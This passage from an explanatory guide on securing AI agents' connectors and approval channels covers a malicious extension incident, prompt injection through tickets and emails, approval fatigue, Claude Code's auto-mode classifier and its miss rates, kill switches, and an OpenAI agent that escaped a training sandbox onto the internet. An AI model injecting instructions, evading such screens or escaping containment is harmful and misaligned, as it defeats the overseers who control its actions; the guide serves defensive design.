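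A few of those records still contained credentials. Starting with these, the attacker reached several of Cursor's internal tools, which held customer-support data and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.

The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Anthropic hadn't published them, and they were never on Open VSX, where the marketplace gets its extensions. Cursor also says the attacker never reached the system it uses to ship its own editor.

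Containment failed because a key that could only read old records led, through several steps, to a credential that could change what users installed. This could seriously affect oversight, because an extension runs on the machine where a developer reads and answers approval requests. Cursor doesn't report any tampering with approvals.

Cursor removed the copies, took the marketplace offline and rebuilt it. It also deactivated the vendor's key and replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. Where possible, it now restricts the network locations from which credentials work, much as Okta did.

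Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October named one malicious version, 2.1.313. The November report adds 2.1.312, so anyone who checked only for 2.1.313 should check again. Cursor warns that uninstalling the extension may not be enough.

Agent records need particular care because an agent's tools may print keys that no person would think to write down. Scanning will miss some of these keys, as Claude Code's masking does. Keeping records for 30 days instead of a year would leave less to steal, but also less evidence for investigating old incidents.

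### An MCP server that exposed customers to one another

A connector can expose data even if nobody steals a token. Asana, which makes work-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. A bug in the server could let users see other organisations' data. According to UpGuard, the bug appears to have been there since the release. Asana found it on 4 June, took the server offline the same day and corrected the code. It notified potentially affected customers on 16 June.

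Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. The exposed information could include task details, comments and uploaded files, but only those the MCP user had permission to access. No outside attack caused the exposure.

The server failed to contain each customer's data. Customers couldn't have prevented this by protecting their tokens better; they could only limit how much data the server could reach. Such a bug can expose less of a company's data if the company connects its agent to one project than if it connects the agent to everything its director can see.

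### Text that poses as an instruction

Some connectors, such as the invoice agent's mail connector, exist to bring in text from outsiders. Willison (2025) discusses a demonstration in which text in an outsider's support ticket caused an agent connected through Atlassian's MCP server to act with an employee's privileges.

Anthropic warns that a Claude Code channel with no sender check is a route for prompt injection. Claude Code also labels each incoming message with the name of its channel. The label helps the model distinguish a monitoring alert from something the developer typed, but it doesn't establish that the sender is authorized to give instructions. Sender checks work well for a chat bridge with three known users but are much less useful for an invoice mailbox, which has to accept mail from new suppliers.

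Suppose the agent reads an email, apparently from the finance manager, saying that the €4,200 payment has been approved. The agent may believe it, but the harness should keep waiting for an answer through the approval relay. This is inconvenient for a manager who really does reply by email, because they have to answer again through the relay.

### Connectors that reach the approvals

If approval requests arrive in a mailbox the agent can open, the agent may be able to answer them itself, so an emailed code doesn't prove that a person approved. An agent that can delete or archive mail could also be misled into hiding a bank's fraud warning from the manager.

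Chat accounts carry a similar risk. If a connector can post under the manager's account, a sender check can't distinguish the connector's messages from the manager's.

According to Google's account of the Drift Email theft, the intruder could reach only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift. An approval mailbox with no connector would have been out of reach. That protection disappears if an administrator connects a tool to every mailbox in the company.

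### Protections and what they cost

Each of the four main protections helps with a different part of the problem:

| Protection | Stolen token | Text posing as an instruction | Agent can reach approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities for agent and supervisor | Limits the thief to the agent's rights | Limits a misled agent to the same rights | Lets a service reject approvals from the agent's account |
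| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Limit what the thief can do and for how long | Narrow scope helps, but early expiry does little | Help if the scope excludes approvals |
| Approval accounts that no connector can reach | Keep approvals out of the thief's reach | Stop a misled agent from using them to approve its own request | Remove the problem |
| Central register of connectors | Speeds up revocation | Shows which connectors carry outsiders' text | Shows which connectors need removing |

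**Separate identities.** An OAuth connector usually acts on behalf of the person who consented, so the service's records may show the finance manager doing things the agent did. If the agent has its own account, the bank can record that the agent prepared a payment and the manager approved it. The bank can also refuse a payment that the same account prepared and approved.

The manufacturer would have to pay for another account, set its permissions and close it when the project ends. For invoices, this takes little work. Suppliers can send bills to a shared address that belongs to the agent, so the manager's mailbox stays unconnected. An assistant that handles the manager's personal email can't work this way, because it needs access to that mailbox.

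Official guidance on agent identity is still early. In February, the US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that, if the project goes ahead, NIST's cybersecurity centre intends to build working examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference talk on 10 November about the next steps. Companies connecting agents now can't wait for the guide, but they will probably have to revise their arrangements when it appears.

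Narrowly scoped tokens cause more interruptions, because the agent has to ask for more access whenever a task needs something new. Under the MCP specification, servers should request everything an action needs at once, since several consent pages for one action would annoy users.

Short access lifetimes cause users little inconvenience when a refresh token renews access silently, but a thief who has that token can renew access too. Requiring fresh consent for each renewal is safer but much more tiresome. An employee with eight connectors sees 416 consent pages a year if each is renewed weekly, compared with 32 if each is renewed quarterly. Weekly renewal adds to approval fatigue, and an agent working overnight will stop if its access expires.

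After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The intruder had first logged in about four and a half days before copying the support cases. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling in that gap (4.54 ÷ 7), and would have helped only if the intruder couldn't also steal the new token from Drift.

Restricting where a token works is often better, because it doesn't interrupt the user. An administrator can limit the token to the vendor's network addresses, as Okta did, or tie it to a cryptographic key that the vendor's software must prove it holds. Address limits take work from both the customer and the vendor. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting them up can take days or weeks of testing, and they may need updating when a vendor moves its servers. Neither method reliably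 stops an intruder who can send requests from inside the vendor's systems.

**Keeping approval accounts out of every connector's reach** is probably the best value of the four options for a small company. The manager uses a separate account or a phone app for approvals, and nobody connects an agent to it. Account recovery also must not use any mailbox an agent can read.

The manager has one more place to check, and the email assistant can't summarise outstanding approvals or remind the manager about them, so some requests will wait longer. A notification that reads only "an approval is waiting" can go to the ordinary inbox, as long as nobody can approve anything from it.

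The central register of agents also needs to record each connector's scopes, who holds its token, when the token was last used and how to revoke it. Regular reviews should then catch leftovers such as Zscaler's unused token. The register also has to cover connections between vendors. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that MCP authorisation can span several systems and organisations.

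Software can enforce part of the register. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can replace Anthropic's default list of permitted channel plugins with the organisation's own. MCP servers that connect many clients to one outside service must record which clients each user has approved, and check that record before forwarding an access request to that service.

The register takes regular work. If a company has 60 connectors and spends 20 minutes reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews take 80 hours a year. Employees also have to wait for approval of new tools, and some will connect them without asking if the wait is too long. A company can reduce the work by limiting quarterly reviews to connectors that handle money, customer records or approvals, and reviewing the rest once a year.

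Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce after the theft, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets and stricter controls. A company that may have to do the same needs to know beforehand which connectors its invoices and payroll depend on, because it will have to reconnect those first.

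## When the channel is hijacked, flooded or silent

Any of the protections described so far can fail. An intruder may take over the finance manager's phone, or the relay may go down on the day the manufacturer pays its staff. The harm then depends largely on the limits and procedures the company set up beforehand.

### Limits the intruder can't lift

The bank's €10,000 cap on the agent's account resets each day, so a company that checks its account once a week could lose €70,000. Adding a monthly cap would lower that figure. Caps also delay legitimate payments. If €38,000 of bills fall due on the same Friday, the company has to spread the payments over four days.

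Many harmful actions involve no payment, so a service has to limit how often they happen. It might cap how many customer records a connector can export in an hour, or how many files an agent can delete. The service should do the counting, because an intruder who controls the harness can reset any count the harness keeps.

A delay helps with actions that nobody can undo. The bank could hold the first payment to any new account for 24 hours and notify a director by a route the agent can't reach. The delay only helps if someone reads the notice in time. A payment submitted at 6 p.m. on Friday would go out at 6 p.m. on Saturday, before anyone returned to the office, so the bank should count the delay in working days. Delaying deletions is less disruptive. Hardly anyone will notice if a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days in an area the agent can't empty.

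These limits only work if the intruder can't change them through the channel that has failed. As a general rule, people should be able to tighten a limit from anywhere but loosen it only in person or with a colleague's agreement. Claude Code applies a version of this rule to Remote Control. According to Anthropic, a settings file stored with a project can turn off automatic remote connections but can't turn them on, so nobody can switch them on for a whole team by adding a line to a shared project.

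"In person" has to mean an action software can't imitate. An intruder with a remote administration tool can click through a settings page on the manager's computer as easily as the manager can. So the €10,000 cap is safer if it's set at the bank, where raising it takes a visit or a separate security device. But then a director on holiday can't raise the cap for an urgent order.

After a break-in, the company needs a log to work out which payments to question, although a log doesn't stop an attack. The harness should send its records to a separate server where the agent's account can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry can also include a hash of the one before, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the log server could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere else.

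The bank's own records are a useful check on the harness's log. If they include a payment with no matching approval in the log, someone has probably used the agent's credentials directly.

### Two administrators for one change

Microsoft Intune is a service with which companies manage their phones and laptops. An administrator can use it to erase a lost laptop, and an intruder with the same account could erase every laptop in the company. Intune's Multi Admin Approval makes that harder:

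1. The company creates an access policy that lists the kinds of change it wants to protect, such as new scripts or device wipes, and the group of people who may approve them.
2. When an administrator requests a protected change, Intune holds it and records the administrator's reason.
3. Someone in the approver group, using a different account, approves or rejects the request. Intune doesn't apply the change without that approval.

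An intruder now needs two accounts, which helps more the more independent the accounts are, as with the phone and the terminal. A second login adds very little if the same person uses both on one laptop. The approver group is also a weak point, because anyone who can edit its membership can appoint an approver. The company has to protect the group and the policy at least as well as the laptops.

For agents, this kind of approval suits changes to the control plane, such as raising a payment limit, adding an approver or connecting a new service, because these changes are rare and have broad effects. If the manufacturer pays 30 invoices a week and changes a limit once a month, requiring two approvers for everything would add about 130 decisions a month, while requiring them only for limit changes would add one.

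Requiring a second approver slows the response to emergencies. An administrator working alone at night has to wake a colleague before replacing a faulty script. The company can keep a rota of second approvers, or exempt changes that only reduce what agents can do.

### Taking access back

Changing the password may not end an intruder's open session. Before the defenders find that session, the intruder could use it to enrol another phone or change the recovery address, which might lock the manager out.

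The following order reduces that risk:

1. **Secure a way in.** An administrator signs in from a clean device with an emergency account that nobody uses for daily work and that doesn't depend on the company's email for recovery. The administrator then saves a list of current sessions and devices, because cancelling them may remove the evidence.
2. **Stop the agents at the services they use.** The bank suspends the agent's payment rights, so the rest of the work can take an hour without costing more money.
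3. **Block new access.** Nobody can enrol a device, create a token or add an approver until the end of the process. Otherwise the intruder can create credentials as fast as the defenders cancel them.
4. **Cancel existing access.** This covers sessions, device credentials, refresh tokens and access tokens. Some services accept an access token without asking whether its issuer has cancelled it, so the administrator may have to block the agent at each service or wait for the token to expire.
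5. **Clear whatever is waiting.** This includes unanswered approval requests, approved actions that haven't run yet and commands queued for machines that are switched off. A manager who returns from lunch could otherwise approve a payment that the intruder requested that morning.
6. **Let people back in one at a time.** The emergency account stays active until at least two administrators have signed in from clean devices.

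Stopping the agents early alerts the intruder, so investigators sometimes prefer to watch quietly first. Waiting may make sense when the intruder is only reading files, but it is hard to justify while an agent can still send money.

The local Claude Code session can keep running after a developer disconnects Remote Control, so the agent may carry on with the last instruction it received. Stopping a Remote Control server doesn't necessarily delete its sessions either, and someone at the computer can bring them back for about four hours. Claude Code reports when another device or session takes over a connection, and a developer who can't explain the change should investigate.

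Companies should time the whole process in a rehearsal. At three minutes each, cancelling 60 connectors by hand takes three hours, far longer than the fake cPGuard update took to spread. A script would help, and so would starting with the connectors that can move money or reach approvals.

### Too many requests

In September 2022 an intruder with a stolen password tried repeatedly to log in to an Uber contractor's account. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone, and the contractor eventually accepted one. According to Uber, the intruder then reached several employees' accounts and internal tools, including Slack.

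Repeating a request works because the intruder needs the person to accept only once. Suppose a tired person accepts an unwanted request 5% of the time. After 50 requests, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the system stops after three refusals, the chance falls to about 14%.

A limit like this should block whatever is sending the requests, not the approver's account. Otherwise an intruder could send three bad requests and prevent the finance manager from approving anything else that day.

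Number matching was the login industry's main fix. The login page displays a number, and the person has to type it into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login has no number to type, so they can no longer let an intruder in by tapping "approve" to make the requests stop. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for login requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023. An intruder can still phone the victim, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number.

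The method helps less with agents. The finance manager did start the invoice agent, so a number would appear on the manager's screen even if the payment was fraudulent. A better check would have the manager type the last four digits of the supplier's account from the company's own records. If the manager types 3301 and the account on the payment order ends in 7786, the bank can refuse the payment. This takes longer than tapping a button, so it probably suits new payees and large amounts rather than every bill.

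### How often people approve

An honest agent can wear down an approver too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them as well, so neither figure proves carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they object more readily when asked about the work as a whole.

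About 62% of users have at some point bypassed Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

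The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. They still did much worse than even the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study who had the least informative display. The tasks differed, but the testers also had much less reason to expect a dangerous request. Real approvers' expectations are closer to those of the testers.

If two approvers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch only about 25%. Two-person approval is good protection against a stolen account but much weaker protection against habitual approval.

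### Letting a model screen the requests

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have blocked 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. This is a strong argument against asking a person about every command.

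The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic leaves the agent's explanations out of the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue for approval, and leaves out text from files and websites because it may contain a prompt injection. A quick filter checks each action and errs on the side of blocking it. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it more slowly, using reasoning.

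On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The second look therefore removes most needless interruptions, but it lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

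In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Weng cites an independent test in which the classifier also missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the agent's task were ambiguous.

Anthropic's other results need careful interpretation. In tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test mainly measures the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence of how much the screen adds.

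Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People could still help by reviewing the actions the screen blocks. As a rough calculation, suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the screen misses 17% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It would block about 483 actions, 83 of them dangerous. A person reviewing only those would find a real danger in about one in six, instead of one in 1,000 when reviewing every action, and would have much more reason to pay attention. That person would never see the 17 dangerous actions the screen missed, so the limits at the bank and other services would still matter.

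When the classifier blocks an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This prevents the agent from trying endless variations until one passes.

Screening seems a good choice for routine shell commands, where the realistic alternative is a developer who clicks "yes" 97% of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The €4,200 transfer also needs the finance manager's approval in a form the bank can verify, which a classifier can't supply.

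### When no answer comes

A company has three basic choices for an agent that loses contact with its supervisor. The agent can fail closed, as the invoice agent does, or fail open, going ahead as if someone had approved. It can also move to a safe state, a condition chosen in advance in which waiting does little harm.

| What the agent is doing | Sensible response to silence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
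| Paying a supplier | Fail closed and hold the payment | Perhaps a late fee |
| Sending fire alarms to staff | Fail open and keep sending them | Some false alarms |
| Running a heat-treatment oven | Lower it to a safe holding temperature | A spoiled batch |
| Moving a customer database | Return to the old database, then wait | Some work to repeat |

Failing closed is the right default for approvals because an attacker then gains nothing by blocking the channel. But failing closed can still do damage if the agent is halfway through a job. Suppose the manufacturer's agent is moving customer records to a new server. It has copied half of them and has begun sending new orders there when the connection fails. If the agent stops then, the old database lacks the latest orders and the new one lacks half the customers.

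A better design would finish the current batch, copy the new orders back to the old server and resume normal service there. The company has to approve that sequence before the move begins. The harness should also be able to carry it out without the model, since the model may be what has gone wrong.

When Claude Code runs without a user interface and is repeatedly blocked, it can't ask a person for help, so it ends the process. This keeps the agent from taking further risks, but a developer who schedules long overnight jobs should divide them into steps that leave everything usable if the process ends between them.

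Restarting can also be dangerous. OpenAI describes an outage that followed the release of a circuit breaker, a protective mechanism that had paused part of the process of assigning computing capacity to models. During the pause, automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took several of the systems that run models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

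An agent that has been waiting for hours should discard its queue and check the current situation before it proposes anything. If many agents are waiting, the company should restart them in small groups. Claude Code reconnects automatically when a laptop comes back online, so if the laptop was asleep during a break-in, the harness should confirm that the session is still permitted before the agent acts.

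### Heartbeats and expiring permissions

If the harness receives no stop order, the supervisor may be satisfied or the connection may be dead. A heartbeat, a short message that the control plane sends at regular intervals, lets the harness distinguish the two. If several heartbeats in a row do not arrive, the harness puts the agent into its safe state.

Suppose the control plane sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the harness stops the agent after three misses in a row, about 30 seconds after the last heartbeat. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, the chance of losing any particular three in a row is one in a million. At 8,640 heartbeats a day, each agent would stop needlessly about once every 116 days, and a company with 1,000 agents would have nearly nine needless stops a day.

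Waiting for five misses would reduce needless stops to about one every three years across all 1,000 agents, but would let a disconnected agent run for 50 seconds instead of 30. Real networks tend to lose many messages together, so the true rates would be higher, and a single outage could stop every agent at once.

Heartbeats depend on the harness reacting properly. Expiring permissions move the check to the service. For example, the bank might accept payments from the agent only while the agent holds a five-minute permission, which the control plane keeps renewing. If the renewals stop, the bank refuses further payments within five minutes, even if an intruder has taken over the harness.

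When permissions expire quickly, everything depends on the control plane that renews them. In December 2024, a fault in the system that managed OpenAI's servers left them unable to look up one another's addresses. Services kept running on cached addresses for a while, then failed as those expired. Longer-lived caches would have kept them running through more of the outage. Similarly, a permission that lasts a day would let an agent work through most failures, but it would also let a hijacked agent keep working. A five-minute permission may be right for payments, and a day-long one for sorting incoming mail.

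Heartbeats and renewals need the same protection against forgery and reuse as other commands. Neither is evidence that anybody is watching, because the control plane can keep renewing permissions while the manager is asleep.

Some rules also treat a person's silence as a reason to stop. TechSpot reports that under safeguards OpenAI announced in August 2026, activity must pause if nobody can dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A flood of false alarms could therefore halt the work unless OpenAI has enough staff to investigate them.

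### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to prevent this. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first gained access and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

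The stop itself failed, although the monitoring worked and the person did their part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's present arrangements, including a central system for tracking and stopping models in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

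According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), Control Room acts on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop function into a program. Those servers check whether a job has permission to run and store the answer for a short time. Because of these stored answers, stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds, a delay OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero.

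An agent that takes an action every two seconds could complete 17 more actions in 35 seconds and 4,500 in two and a half hours. The delay matters more for large groups. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and at the same pace they could take about 170,000 actions in the 35 seconds before they all stopped.

If staff had used a 35-second stop as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the incident would have lasted just under 16 minutes, including the 12 minutes before the alert. With a stop this fast, OpenAI would gain more from detecting problems sooner than from making the stop even faster.

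Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop programs the agent has already started, such as one that deletes old files. A complete stop has to end those programs and suspend the agent's credentials as well. A small manufacturer can't control its AI provider's servers, but it can do both of these things and shut down the harness.

### Why a stop order needs authentication

Letting anyone stop an agent is risky, because a false stop order is an attack on availability. A criminal could halt the invoice agent at the end of every month and demand money to leave it alone, or halt an intrusion-detection agent just before breaking in.

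The checks on a stop order should still be lighter than those on an approval. Suppose a needless stop costs the manufacturer €500 and failing to make a necessary one costs €50,000. If stop orders are rare, the company should obey any order with more than about a 1% chance of being justified. This threshold no longer works if a stranger can send the order again as soon as the agent restarts, since 100 false stops would also cost €50,000.

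A reasonable compromise is to let any of perhaps ten named employees stop the agent after one quick check on a device they already carry. The device signs the stop order, which has the same safeguards against reuse as any other command. Restarting the agent should require one of the two or three designated approvers. If an unsigned stop order arrives, the harness can alert the approvers without obeying it.

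The harness should check the signature itself. If the check depended on the company's normal login service, an outage of that service would prevent employees from stopping the agent. A power switch in a locked room is a good backup for an agent that runs on the company's own machines, though cutting the power won't bring the agent to a safe state or recall a payment that has already reached the bank.

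OpenAI has accepted some of the risk of needless stops. If Control Room goes down, the output of OpenAI's most advanced models in research stops too, so anyone who could disable Control Room could also halt that work. This seems the right choice for research, because losing an afternoon of training is much less serious than having a model that nobody can stop. A hospital whose agent passes urgent test results to doctors should instead have the results go straight to the ward when the control system fails.
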